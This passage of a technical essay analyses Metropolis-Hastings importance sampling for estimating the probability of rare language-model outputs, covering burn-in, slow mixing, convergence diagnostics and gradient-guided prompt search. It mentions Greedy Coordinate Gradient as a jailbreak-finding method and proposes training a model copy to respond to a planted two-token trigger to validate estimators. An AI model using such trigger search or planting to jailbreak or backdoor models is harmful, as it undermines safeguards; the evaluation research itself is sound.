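The walk moves to b with probability 0.826 × 0.231 = 0.191, which is exactly the Gibbs probability.

The match is exact only because the reverse gradient is correct. If the gradient at the new prompt also put the other tokens 4 below b, the normalisers would cancel and the ratio would be e¹⁻⁴, or 0.050. The walk would then move to b with probability 0.041. It would also return from b less often than Gibbs sampling does, so the long-run proportions would still be right but take longer to reach.

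Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. Suppose b raises the logit by 4 but the gradient estimate is only 1. The step then proposes b with probability 0.191, whereas Gibbs sampling would choose it with probability 0.826. The walk accepts every such proposal because the acceptance ratio is greater than 1, but the program still has to pick this position about five times on average before the walk moves to b, compared with 1.2 times under Gibbs sampling. If the gradient underestimates a token's effect badly enough, the token may never be proposed in a run of ordinary length. This is the more worrying error for rare events, since the missing token may be the one that triggers the event.

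### How accurate the gradient is in practice

Gradient errors in a real language model may be larger than the example's error of 3. Du and colleagues built a text sampler whose steps resemble those of MHIS. It replaces one token at a time, uses the gradient to approximate the Gibbs probabilities, and corrects the result with Metropolis-Hastings. They report that using the gradient directly leads to an acceptance rate near zero, because a linear approximation is very inaccurate for tokens whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) are far from the current token's. They solved this by penalising tokens with distant embeddings, which MHIS does not do.

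MHIS could have a much higher acceptance rate because it approximates less, but Wu and Hilton do not report the rate. In Du and colleagues' setting, the gradient has to approximate the probability that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, assigns to the entire text, and replacing one word can change the probability of every later word. MHIS uses exact values for the input probabilities pᵢ and approximates only a single logit.

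Even a high acceptance rate would not show that the walk works well. Robert ran 10,000 steps on a one-dimensional distribution with several peaks. When he proposed changes of up to 1 in either direction, the walk rejected about half of them, and its samples matched the target. When he limited the changes to 0.1, the walk accepted more than 90% because such small changes hardly change the probability, but it explored only one peak. In MHIS, a walk could likewise accept most of its proposals while staying on one side of a barrier of improbable prompts.

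### The cost of a step

Computing the acceptance ratio requires a forward pass for the logits and a backward pass for the gradient, at both x and x′. The program can reuse the results for x from the step in which the walk moved there, so each new step needs only one forward and one backward pass, both at x′. The backward pass is necessary even when x′ is rejected, because the reverse proposal probability depends on the gradient at x′.

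A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one MHIS step takes about as much as three draws in naive sampling. Comparing the methods at the same number of model calls therefore somewhat favours MHIS. Delayed acceptance could reduce the computation by using a fast approximation to reject some proposals before running the full model.

Exact Gibbs sampling would take much more compute at most positions, because it has to run the model once for every token allowed at the chosen position. That could mean up to 48,262 forward passes for a single step, which the gradient replaces with one backward pass. But exact Gibbs sampling is practical where only a few tokens are possible. For example, the last letter in the icl prompts has 26 possible values, and the pronoun in the caps prompts is either "He" or "She".

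Some steps leave the input unchanged because they propose the token that is already there. In the three-token example this happens 17% of the time. Du and colleagues call such proposals a waste of computation and exclude them from their one-token sampler. MHIS allows them, and they are especially common in prompts with fixed tokens. An icl prompt has 29 tokens, but only the nine words and the final letter vary. Wu and Hilton's pseudocode picks among all positions with equal probability, so if their program does the same, about two thirds of its steps on icl prompts leave the prompt unchanged. Picking only among the ten variable positions would make the walk almost three times as fast without extra computation, and the proof of detailed balance would still hold.

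### Greedy search lacks a reverse term

Wu and Hilton adapted their proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find prompts that jailbreak language models. That algorithm also uses gradients to select promising replacement tokens, then tests a batch of candidates on the model and keeps the best one.

In the three-token example, a greedy search for a high target logit would move to b and stay there, whereas q gives b a probability of only 0.191. Greedy search is better at finding a prompt with a high logit, but it cannot estimate a probability because how often it visits a prompt has no known relation to p or q. Finding one prompt that triggers the event shows that the event is possible, and that prompt's probability under p is a lower bound on the event's total probability. When a prompt has dozens of random tokens, this bound is usually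 far too small to be useful.

Wu and Hilton say that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an importance-sampling method, as long as one can compute the necessary ratios. MHIS makes these ratios computable by drawing the replacement at random, with known probabilities for both the change and its reverse.

### Letting the gradient choose the position

MHIS uses the gradient to choose a token but picks the position at random. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient for both choices. Its sampler, Gibbs With Gradients, weights every possible single change and draws one according to those weights. The paper motivates this with images of handwritten digits. The pixels worth changing are at the edges of the digit, but most pixels belong to the background and almost never change, so a sampler that picks pixels at random wastes most of its steps.

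The sampler gives each change a weight of exp(d/2), where d is the gradient's estimate of the change in the logarithm of the target probability. For MHIS, the corresponding weight would be

√(pᵢ(b)/pᵢ(a)) × exp([g_b(x) − g_a(x)]/(2T)).

The factor of one half comes from *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (Zanella, 2017), which asks how strongly a proposal should favour more probable neighbours. For example, a long prompt might have many independent positions, each with token *a* or *b*, where q makes *a* nine times as likely as *b*. If the weight of each change is the full ratio q(x′)/q(x), changing a *b* to an *a* has weight 9 and the opposite change has weight 1/9. A walk that accepted every proposal would then make *a* 81 times as common as *b*, and Metropolis-Hastings would correct this by rejecting about eight in nine of the changes from *b* to *a*. With square roots,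 the weights are 3 and 1/3, so the walk makes *a* nine times as common as *b*, as q requires, and Metropolis-Hastings needs to reject almost no changes.

More generally, Zanella considered proposals whose weight is some function h(t) of the ratio t = q(x′)/q(x). For small changes, a walk without rejections approximately follows the target if and only if h(t) = t × h(1/t). Both √t and t/(1+t) satisfy this condition. He also proved that for any weight function that violates the condition, some function that satisfies it is at least as efficient, up to a factor. This factor approaches 1 in high dimensions if a single change hardly affects the total weight of the available changes.

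MHIS first picks a position and then compares only the tokens at that position, so the set of alternatives is the same before and after the change. The full weight therefore gives the exact Gibbs probabilities whenever the gradient is accurate, and MHIS does not need to halve its exponent. The half weight is appropriate when the proposal chooses among changes at all positions at once, because the set of alternatives then changes with every move.

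Computing the exact ratio for every possible change would take one model call per change. Gibbs With Gradients needs only the gradients at the old and new inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues prove that this reduces efficiency by at most a constant factor, which depends on how quickly the gradient changes between neighbouring inputs. For one simple physics model, they calculate that each step is at least 67% as efficient as a step using exact ratios. The guarantee is much weaker when gradients change rapidly, as they may in transformers.

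For MHIS, this approach would need no extra model calls, because a single backward pass already gives the gradient at every position. It would also avoid the fixed tokens in icl prompts, since they have no alternatives to put on the list. Wu and Hilton do not report trying it, so it is unknown whether it would improve their estimates.

### Using the rejected proposals

By the time the walk rejects a prompt, the program has run the model on it and checked whether it triggers the event. MHIS makes no further use of this result. *On a Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling estimator* (Rudolf and Sprungk, 2020) studies an estimator that does use rejected proposals. Despite the similar name, it is a different method from MHIS, because it estimates an average under the walk's own target distribution. It averages over all proposals, including the rejected ones, and weights each by its probability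 under the target divided by the probability with which the walk proposed it.

For long runs, the variance of Rudolf and Sprungk's estimator contains no term for the correlation between successive samples. But their theory assumes that every state can be proposed from every other state in a single step. MHIS does not satisfy this assumption, because two prompts that differ at several positions are several steps apart. Replacing all tokens at once would satisfy it, but most proposals would then be poor. Rudolf and Sprungk saw improvements in examples of moderate dimension, but they do not guarantee that their estimator beats the usual one.

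A simpler idea, attributed to Frenkel, also works with one-token changes. Instead of recording only the prompt chosen by the random draw, the program counts both the current and proposed prompts, each weighted by its probability of being chosen. In the three-token example, each proposal of b would count as 0.231 of a sample at b and 0.769 of a sample at a. If b triggered the event, even a rejected proposal would make the estimate positive, which could prevent some zero estimates. This would require no extra model calls, but Delmas and Jourdain found that it does not always reduce the variance for Metropolis-Hastings. Douc and Robert offer a method that guarantees a reduction by replacing the random number of repeats with a less variable estimate of its mean, but it generally needs more proposals and so more model calls.

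## Burn-in and why early iterations are discarded

MHIS starts each walk at a prompt drawn from p, but it treats the prompts it records as samples from q. Because the early prompts of a walk still resemble samples from p, MHIS runs the walk for a while before recording anything. This initial stretch is called the burn-in, or warm-up.

### Bias from the start and noise from the length

Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, split the error of a finite walk into two parts:

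expected squared error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the gap between the true value and the average result over all possible runs. It arises because the walk starts from the wrong distribution, and a longer burn-in reduces it. The variance is the scatter of individual runs around their average, and recording more steps reduces it. (The MHIS estimate also has the small bias of any ratio, which would remain even with perfect samples from q.)

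The number of recorded steps needed depends on the question. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model of an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, using four walks with 1,000 burn-in steps each. With 1,000 recorded steps per walk, the median recovery time was 1.85 days in all five repetitions. With only 10 recorded steps per walk, it was between 1.79 and 1.86 days, which is just as useful to a doctor. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more recorded steps. In the Gaussian example, even 40 independent samples from q at the best tilt would contain only about 0.2 hits on average, so MHIS needs a long recording phase as well as an adequate burn-in.

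### Geometric convergence

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far a walk is from q after t steps. It is the largest difference, over all sets of prompts, between the probability that the walk is in the set after t steps and the set's probability under q. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, the distances are 3/4, 1/4, 1/12, 1/36 and 1/108, each a third of the one before.

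This pattern is called geometric convergence. In general, the distance after t steps is at most C × ρᵗ, for some constant C and rate ρ below 1. Because the number of prompts is finite, the convergence conditions that MHIS meets also guarantee this geometric rate.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it leaves ρ unspecified. Over 1,024 steps, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 30,000 if ρ is 0.99, but only to 36% of its initial value if ρ is 0.999, and to 90% if ρ is 0.9999. One could in principle calculate ρ from a table of the step probabilities between all pairs of prompts, but there are far too many prompts for that.

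Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, note that published bounds typically contain unspecified quantities, so nobody can evaluate them for a given number of steps. Hobert and Jones, in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, write that finding a rigorous burn-in length requires a detailed study of the particular chain, so most users do not look for one. For MHIS, such a study would have to establish how a transformer's target logit responds to changes in the prompt, separately for each target token.

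### The MHIS schedule

Wu and Hilton run 32 independent walks for each target token. Each walk takes 1,024 burn-in steps and then 2,048 recorded steps, so the walks record 65,536 prompts in total, which account for the whole nominal budget of 2¹⁶ model calls. The burn-in brings the total to 98,304, so MHIS discards a third of its steps and takes 50% more samples than ITGIS or QLD, Wu and Hilton's method that extrapolates from the model's activations. Each target token has its own q, so the program has to repeat the burn-in for each of the 256 tokens in a test.

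The prompts have between 21 and 34 tokens and each step picks one position at random, so the burn-in picks each position about 30 to 49 times on average. That is similar to the few dozen sweeps (one proposal per particle) that Metropolis and colleagues ran in 1953. But Atchadé and Jacob also mention a run of a trillion steps for sampling maps of electoral districts, so earlier runs are little help in choosing a burn-in length.

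The program does not always change the token at the position it picks. If only one proposal in 30 changed a token, each position in a 34-token prompt would change about once during the entire burn-in.

### Why leftover early prompts do so much damage

If 1% of the samples in an ordinary average of a quantity between 0 and 1 are wrong, the result changes by at most 0.01. MHIS is far more sensitive to wrong samples because the prompts that p typically produces have low target logits and therefore carry the largest weights.

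In the Gaussian example, the tilt raises the mean of the target logit by s standard deviations. The average weight is proportional to exp(s²/2) for prompts from p and to exp(−s²/2) for prompts from q, so a prompt from p counts exp(s²) times as much on average as one from q. At s = 2.2, which is close to the best tilt, this factor is about 126.

Suppose that 1% of the recorded prompts, about 655 out of 65,536, still follow p. If we scale the weights to average 1 over prompts from q, the denominator of the estimate should be 1 but is 0.99 + 0.01 × 126 = 2.25. The prompts from p add almost nothing to the numerator, since only one in a million of them triggers the event. The estimate falls to 0.99/2.25, or 44% of the true value. A total variation distance of 1% would be small enough for most purposes, but here it can more than halve the estimate.

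How quickly a walk loses this excess depends on the model. In the easiest case, the target logit is a sum of many small, independent contributions, one per position, and the gradient is exact. A position then follows q after the program first picks it. For a prompt of 34 tokens and s = 2.2, the average weight falls as follows.

| Steps since the start | Average weight, relative to prompts from q |
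|---|---|
| 0 | 126 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 1.01 |

If MHIS recorded the first 2,048 steps of such a walk without any burn-in, its estimate would be more than a third too low. Discarding the first 100 steps would reduce the error to less than 1%. The actual burn-in of 1,024 steps also allows for somewhat slower walks, but not for much slower ones. If a walk approached q ten times more slowly, the estimate would be only about 8% too low. For a walk a hundred times slower, it would be too low by a factor of several hundred, because most recorded prompts would still have large weights and very few would trigger the event.

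### Geyer's case against burn-in

Not all statisticians think burn-in is necessary. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, calls it "mostly harmless" and says that leaving it out is not a mistake. He considers it just one way of finding a good starting point, and not a particularly good one. His rule is that "any point you don't mind having in a sample" is a good starting point.

Geyer also argues that the starting bias hardly matters in a long run, because over n steps the bias in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In one of his examples, each value of a walk is 0.99 times the previous one plus random noise, and the walk starts 10 standard deviations from the mean. It needs several hundred steps to get near the mean, but including them in an average over 10,000 steps would produce a bias of only about 0.10 standard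 deviations, compared with a random error of 0.14. Over 40,000 steps, the bias would be 0.025 and the random error 0.07.

The argument about long runs also applies to MHIS, but the large early weights mean the runs must be longer. In the easy case above, the excess weight of the early prompts equals the weight of about 1,060 ordinary prompts. This is a serious error in a walk of 2,048 steps but a minor one (less than 2%) in a walk of 65,536.

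Geyer's advice on where to start is harder to follow. He recommends starting each run where the last one ended, which would work for a second estimate with the same target token. But the first run still has to find a suitable prompt, and its end point does not help with another token, because q is different. He also suggests using optimisation to find a peak of the target distribution and starting there, provided that the peak lies in a region of appreciable probability, but for a rare behaviour nobody knows in advance which regions these are.

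A starting prompt already known to trigger the event is not typical of q either. In the Gaussian example at s = 2.2, only about 0.5% of samples from q are triggers. If an extra 1% of the recorded prompts were triggers left over from such a start, the estimate would almost triple. The walk might also stay among prompts similar to the known trigger and never reach other, more important families. Starting from p tends to make the estimate too low instead, but it requires no knowledge of the triggers, whereas starting from a trigger first requires a successful search for one.

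### Many short walks or one long one

Splitting a computation into many walks multiplies the total burn-in, because each walk has to get from p to q by itself. With a single walk, MHIS could have discarded 1,024 steps instead of 32,768. Adding walks doesn't shorten the burn-in each one needs. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) explains that more walks reduce only the variance of the pooled estimate, while the bias depends on the length of each walk. Many short walks can therefore give consistent but wrong results.

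MHIS uses many walks for speed. A graphics processor can run the model on 32 prompts at once, but the steps within a walk have to happen one after another. The MHIS schedule takes 3,072 rounds of 32 prompts. A single walk with the same number of recorded prompts would take more than 66,000 rounds, each leaving most of the processor idle.

Geyer prefers one long run, partly because a run sometimes reaches an important new region only after weeks, and someone who needs hundreds of runs can't make each one that long. Margossian and Gelman recommend at least three runs from different starting points, because disagreement between them can reveal a problem.

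As a starting point, Margossian and Gelman suggest discarding roughly the first half of every walk. The burn-in then grows with the run, so the user does not need to know ρ. If convergence is geometric, discarding half of n steps makes the remaining bias shrink roughly like ρ to the power n/2, which eventually falls much faster than 1/n. Their fraction is large partly because statistical software often uses the warm-up to tune the sampler as well. That reason does not apply to MHIS, because Wu and Hilton set the temperature beforehand.

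Discarding too many iterations does little harm compared with the possible effect of contamination from early ones. If a walk was already close to q at the start, discarding half of it increases the standard error by 41%, and discarding a third, as MHIS does, increases it by 22%.

### Removing the starting bias with coupled walks

Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, remove the starting bias altogether by running walks in pairs. Both walks, X and Y, start from the same distribution and follow the same rule, but X is one step ahead. The program coordinates their random choices so that eventually X after t steps is in the same state as Y after t − 1 steps (Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁). From then on, Y follows the same path as X, one step behind.

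Let h be the quantity whose average under q we want. This average equals the average of h(Xₖ) after some number of steps k, plus all the changes that later steps would make to it:

E over q of h = E[h(Xₖ)] + sum over t > k of (E[h(Xₜ)] − E[h(Xₜ₋₁)]).

Since Xₜ₋₁ and Yₜ₋₁ have the same distribution, we can replace h(Xₜ₋₁) with h(Yₜ₋₁). The differences h(Xₜ) − h(Yₜ₋₁) are zero once the walks meet, so the program only has to add up a finite number of them. The result is correct on average for any k. In practice, the program averages the estimates for all steps from k to a later step m. This gives the usual average after burn-in plus a correction, which is zero if the walks meet early enough.

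For MHIS, the two walks could pick the same position at each step. The program would draw their replacement tokens jointly, so that the tokens match as often as the two lists of proposal probabilities allow. If one list gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2, the draws can match 70% of the time. The program would also use the same random number for both walks when deciding whether to accept each replacement. The walks meet only when they have the same token at every position.

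Burn-in is still useful when walks are coupled. Jacob and colleagues tested a target distribution with two peaks, which their walk could easily jump between. With k = m = 1, the method was about 1,900 times less efficient than an ordinary long walk, because the corrections were very noisy. With k = 200 and m = 2,000, it needed about 1.3 times as much computation as the ordinary walk for the same precision. They advise choosing k large enough that nearly all pairs meet before step k, and making m five or ten times as large as k. If 99% of MHIS pairs met within 1,000 steps, this would mean walks of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, longer than the present 3,072.

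The MHIS estimate is also a ratio of two averages. Coupled walks can make the numerator and the denominator unbiased, but the ratio would still have some bias with a finite number of pairs. The corrections can also make an estimate negative, which would be a problem for a denominator or a probability.

A more basic limitation is that the method, like naive sampling, is unbiased but can still give a badly wrong estimate when it misses rare events. In the same two-peak experiment, Jacob and colleagues made the steps smaller, so that jumps between the peaks became rare, and started nearly all the walks near the same peak. The pairs met after 9 steps on average. A thousand pairs gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.799 to 0.816 for a probability whose true value was 0.421. Another 9,000 pairs gave an interval from −0.353 to 1.595, because in a few of them one walk jumped to the other peak before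 the pair met, which produced very large corrections.

### What a longer burn-in cannot repair

Burn-in only discards early prompts, so it cannot make up for a region that the walks have not found. Suppose that the triggers are exactly the prompts in a separate region that makes up half of q, and that a walk outside it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering it at each step. With the MHIS schedule, there is a 37% chance that none of the 32 walks enters the region by the end, in which case the estimate is exactly 0. On average, only 2% of the recorded prompts come from the region instead of 50%, which makes the estimate about 50 times too low. Doubling the burn-in to 2,048 steps would raise that share only to 3%. Each walk would need on the order of 100,000 steps before the share came close to one half.

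## Slow mixing and the errors it causes

A walk mixes slowly if its starting point still affects where it is likely to be after many steps. The last example assumed slow mixing by giving the walk a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering the important region at each step. Walks over text can easily be that slow, because each step changes only one token.

*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) defines a chain's mixing time as the smallest t such that, for any two starting states, the distributions of the chain's state after t steps differ by at most 1/4 in total variation distance. In most applications, nobody knows the mixing time. For a chain with 2¹⁰⁰ states, it could be 1,000 steps or 2⁵⁰.

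### A trigger made of two tokens

Suppose prompts have 30 tokens and the target event occurs only when position 5 holds token A and position 20 holds token B. Under p, each of these tokens has probability 0.001 at its position, so the true probability of the event is 10⁻⁶. The target logit is 13.8T higher when both tokens are present and is otherwise the same for all prompts. Since e¹³·⁸ is about a million, q puts half its mass on prompts with both tokens. This is the ideal share for the MHIS ratio, and 65,536 independent samples from q would give an error below 1%.

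A walk has much more trouble finding the pair. Either token alone has no effect on the logit, so until the walk has one of them, the gradient gives no guidance and the walk draws replacement tokens with the same probabilities as p. It picks position 5 once in 30 steps and then draws A once in 1,000 times, so A turns up about once in 30,000 steps. The same is true of B at position 20, so one of the two turns up about once in 15,000 steps. If it is A, and the gradient is accurate, the gradient now shows that B would raise the logit by 13.8T, and the walk almost certainly inserts B the next time it picks position 20. But it is equally likely to pick position 5 first and almost certainly replace A. Half of these attempts therefore fail, and the walk needs about 30,000 steps on average to find the pair.

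An MHIS walk has only 3,072 steps, while the mixing time is about 21,000 steps. Each walk has about a 10% chance of finding the pair, so about three of the 32 walks find it. Leaving the pair for good also takes about 30,000 steps on average, so most walks that find it stay there until the end.

With an accurate gradient, the walk accepts every proposal whether or not it finds the pair, so its acceptance rate can't be used to detect a failure to find it. For simple random walks in continuous spaces, the acceptance rate is useful for choosing a step size. Robert cites an ideal rate of about 1/4, derived for a Gaussian target.

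### Errors in both directions

The estimate depends on the share f of recorded prompts that contain the pair. Each such prompt has about one millionth the weight of an ordinary prompt, so the estimate is approximately 10⁻⁶ × f/(1 − f).

| Share of recorded prompts with the pair | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Zero estimate |
| 5% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 19 times too low |
| 50% | 10⁻⁶ | None |
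| 95% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 times too high |
| 100% | 1 | A million times too high |

With the MHIS schedule, the average share is 6.3%, which makes the estimate about 15 times too low. In about 4% of runs, none of the 32 walks reaches the pair and the estimate is 0. MHIS is still much more likely than naive sampling to show that the event is possible, since 98,304 draws from p would include the pair in only 9% of runs.

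If all 32 walks started from a prompt with the pair, the typical estimate would be about 15 times too high, and 4% of runs would return 1. Because MHIS starts from p, its estimates are more likely to be too low, which is usually the worse error for a safety test. Parulekar and Liu point out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or misdirected auditing.

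Longer walks would solve the problem but require much more computation. With 32 walks of 100,000 steps each, and the first third discarded, the estimate would be about 5% too low on average, with a random error of about 25%. These 3.2 million steps take about as much computation as 9.6 million draws in naive sampling, which would have a random error of 32%. At this level of accuracy, MHIS has hardly any advantage over naive sampling in the example.

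### Correlated samples and unequal weights

Successive prompts in a walk resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent samples. The autocorrelation at lag k measures this for a given quantity. It is the correlation between the quantity's present value and its value k steps later, once the walk follows q. Writing ρₖ for this correlation, Robert gives the effective sample size of n steps as

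n / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …).

In the example, the indicator for the pair (1 when it is present, 0 otherwise) has an autocorrelation that shrinks by only one part in 15,000 with each step, so the sum in the formula is about 30,000. A single walk of 65,536 steps is then equivalent to only two or three independent samples. The same walk is equivalent to about 1,100 independent samples for estimating how often some common token appears at position 10, because that position gets a fresh token every 30 steps on average. The effective sample size therefore has to be calculated for the quantity of interest.

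The loss from autocorrelation is separate from the loss from unequal importance weights. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) mentions that statisticians use the name "effective sample size" for both. The version based on weights ignores the order of the samples, so it cannot detect autocorrelation. In the example, it is 32,768 for a walk that follows q. If no walk finds the pair, all the weights are equal and it reaches its maximum of 65,536, even though the estimate is 0. A weaker tilt makes the weights more equal, but reducing the error from autocorrelation requires longer walks or better moves.

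Published results also show that an effective sample size may reveal little about precision. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports effective sample sizes of 746 and 752 for two variants of the method, but the stated uncertainty of the first variant's estimate is 22 times that of the second. Its tables also give the zero rate, the share of runs that return 0, which is a more direct sign of trouble.

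### What makes walks over text slow

Robert warns that updating one component at a time can make convergence slow, and in extreme cases prevent it. The problem gets worse quickly as the number of tokens in a trigger grows. If the event needed three tokens like A and B, and no two of them had any effect without the third, a walk would need about 15 million steps to find all three. Interactions between tokens are the reason for preferring MHIS to ITGIS, but they can also slow down MHIS's walks.

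The figure of 30,000 steps for two tokens assumes that the gradient points to B as soon as A is in place. If the gradient stayed flat, the walk would have to draw B by chance as well, which would take about 15 million steps. The 32 walks would then return 0 in more than 99% of runs. Gradients can also lead the walk away from the trigger. If either token alone lowered the logit by 4.6T, an accurate gradient would make the walk propose it 100 times less often, and finding the pair would take about 3 million steps.

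The temperature of the tilt affects how long a walk stays with the triggers it finds. The next table varies only this temperature, with T as the original value. The time at the pair includes brief interruptions in which one token is missing.

| Temperature | Share of q with the pair | Steps to find the pair | Steps at the pair | Result with the MHIS schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2T | 0.1% | 45,000 | 45 | Correct on average, but 0 in 23% of runs |
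| T | 50% | 30,000 | 30,000 | About 15 times too low, and 0 in 4% of runs |
| T/2 | 99.9999% | 30,000 | 30 billion | About 14 million times too low, and 0 in 4% of runs |

Lowering the temperature to T/2 makes the error far worse and does not help the walk find the pair, since the first token still has to appear by chance. The weights now correct for a tilt that should multiply the pair's frequency by 10¹², so if only 7% of the recorded prompts contain the pair, the estimate is tiny. At 2T the walks visit the pair only once or twice in the whole run, so the estimate is noisy, but the visits are short enough that it is correct on average. This is a second reason to prefer a tilt that is slightly too weak, besides the loss of precision in the denominator. It is also why tempering methods let walks move between temperatures.

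Triggers may also form several separate families. To get from one family to another, a walk usually has to replace tokens that raise the logit, which it seldom does at a low temperature. If the walks find only a family that accounts for 1% of the event's probability, the estimate is 100 times too low. But it is positive and may be similar in every run, so it looks more trustworthy than an estimate of zero.

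### Comparing the walks with each other

The most common convergence diagnostic is the Gelman-Rubin statistic, written R̂. It compares how much a quantity varies within each walk with how much it varies across all of them:

R̂ = √(estimated total variance / average variance within a walk).

If the walks are exploring the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. If they are stuck in different places, each walk varies less than all the walks combined, so R̂ is larger. The usual version splits each walk in half first, so that a steady drift within a walk also raises R̂. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using samples only if R̂ is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400. Gelman and Rubin originally accepted R̂ values up to 1.1.

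*Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) adapts the statistic to many short walks, where ordinary R̂ can wrongly indicate that the walks have not converged. The average of a short walk is noisy even if the walk has converged, so R̂ cannot fall below about √(1 + 1/m), where m is the effective sample size of one walk. For a 30-token prompt whose positions contribute independently to the logit, half an MHIS walk has an effective sample size of about 17. R̂ would then be about 1.03, above the recommended limit, even if the walks were sampling q perfectly.

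Nested R̂ compares the averages of groups of walks. The walks in a group start from the same prompt but use different random numbers. Averaging over the M walks in a group reduces the random noise but leaves any influence of the shared starting prompt. If each walk contributes one recorded state, the statistic should be close to √(1 + 1/M) after convergence. Margossian and colleagues tested it with 2,048 walks in 16 groups of 128, for which they set a limit of about 1.004. With the MHIS burn-in, that many walks would need about two million steps in total before recording any states, which is 32 times the nominal budget.

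The table below applies these checks to the two-token example. In the middle column, one walk finds the pair during burn-in, another finds it a quarter of the way through recording, and a third finds it three quarters of the way through, so 6.25% of the recorded prompts contain it. For the last column, we assume that the other tokens also change the target logit slightly, because R̂ is undefined for a quantity that never varies.

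| Check | Three walks find the pair | No walk finds the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 100% |
| Effective sample size from the weights | 61,440 | about 65,536 |
| Effective sample size from autocorrelation, using all walks together | A few dozen | about 1,100 |
| R̂ with split walks | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Nested R̂, starting from p | Usually as if converged | As if converged |
| Doubling the run | Estimate roughly doubles | Estimate usually becomes positive |

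R̂ and the effective sample size calculated from all walks together both give a clear warning when only some of the walks have found the pair. An effective sample size calculated from one walk may not, because a walk that stays in one region can appear to mix well there. Vehtari and colleagues warn that calculating it from one walk can drastically overestimate the effective sample size when the target distribution has several separate peaks.

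Nested R̂ misses the problem in the example because the starting prompts are too similar. Almost none of them contains A or B, so all groups have the same small chance of finding the pair. Their averages agree up to random noise, even though all are far below the correct share of one half. Ordinary R̂ detects the difference between individual walks, which nested R̂ averages away. Margossian and colleagues show that the starting points must be widely spread relative to the bias. In Bayesian work, statisticians often expect the prior to provide enough spread. MHIS starts from p, which plays the role of the prior, but p produces the pair only once in a million draws.

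A known trigger would make a better second starting point. In the example, walks started from p typically give an estimate 15 times too low, and walks started from the pair give one 15 times too high. The large gap would reveal the slow mixing, and the true probability would lie between the two estimates. But this test requires a known trigger, and both sets of walks could still miss another family.

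Doubling the burn-in and the recording phase raises the average share of prompts with the pair from 6.3% to 11.8%, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 7.5 instead of 15. If an estimate keeps growing as the walks get longer, that is good evidence that the walks are too short. If the first run returned 0, a further 3,072 steps would find the pair in 96% of cases. With the flat gradient, however, the original run and the longer one would both return 0 about 99% of the time.

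It also matters which quantity R̂ is calculated for, because walks can have similar average target logits but differ in their highest values, where the event occurs. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, one of four walks had only a third of the others' variance, yet the traditional R̂ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. They therefore also calculate R̂ for the distance from the median, which is sensitive to differences in the tails. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version that measures convergence separately at different quantiles. For MHIS, one should at least calculate R̂ for the target event itself. Wu and Hilton report neither R̂ nor autocorrelations, but they had ground-truth probabilities, which are a stronger check.

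### A region that no walk has visited

None of these checks can detect a region that all the walks have missed. A second model could match the first on every prompt the program has evaluated and every gradient it has computed, even if the pair has no effect in the second model. With the same random numbers, the program would produce the same record for both models, so any diagnostic calculated from that record would give the same result, although the event has probability 10⁻⁶ in the first model and 0 in the second.

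Bhatnagar and colleagues prove a related result for diagnostics that are given the complete rule by which the chain moves and a correct upper limit on its mixing time. The diagnostic only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its stationary distribution after t steps from one that is still far from it after c × t steps, for some constant c. For a given starting state, this is at least as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If the diagnostic has to cover the worst starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, which means at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Under standard assumptions, these results rule out an efficient diagnostic that works for every chain, though a particular walk over prompts may still be easy to analyse.

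A zero estimate from MHIS is harder to interpret than one from naive sampling. If naive sampling finds no hits, it still gives an upper bound on the probability, but the MHIS random walk gives no such bound unless we know how well it mixes. The walk may even miss an event that is fairly common under p, if the event tends to occur on inputs where the target logit is low but all the competing logits are even lower.

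### Planting triggers of known probability

A developer can test the walks by planting a trigger with a known probability. Because p is a product distribution, two tokens with probability 0.001 each form a pair with probability exactly 10⁻⁶. In the simplest version, the developer adds an artificial bonus to the target logit whenever both tokens are present, and uses the walks to estimate the probability of this event. A more realistic version is to train a copy of the model to produce the target token in response to the pair. The walk then relies on the gradients of a trained network, which may be less helpful than those of an artificial bonus. The developer also has to check that the training has not created other triggers.

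The test has to compare the estimates with the known probability, not just check whether the walks find the trigger. In the two-token example, the walks would find the planted pair in 96% of runs, but the estimate would still be about 15 times too low. Repeating the test with 20 different pairs would make this bias obvious.

If the walks fail this test, they cannot be relied on for triggers of that kind. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real trigger may involve more tokens or have more misleading gradients. The test can also use events that occur naturally and often enough for naive sampling to measure, as in Wu and Hilton's tuning of T, but a walk may find these events more easily than rare ones.

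### Changing several tokens at once

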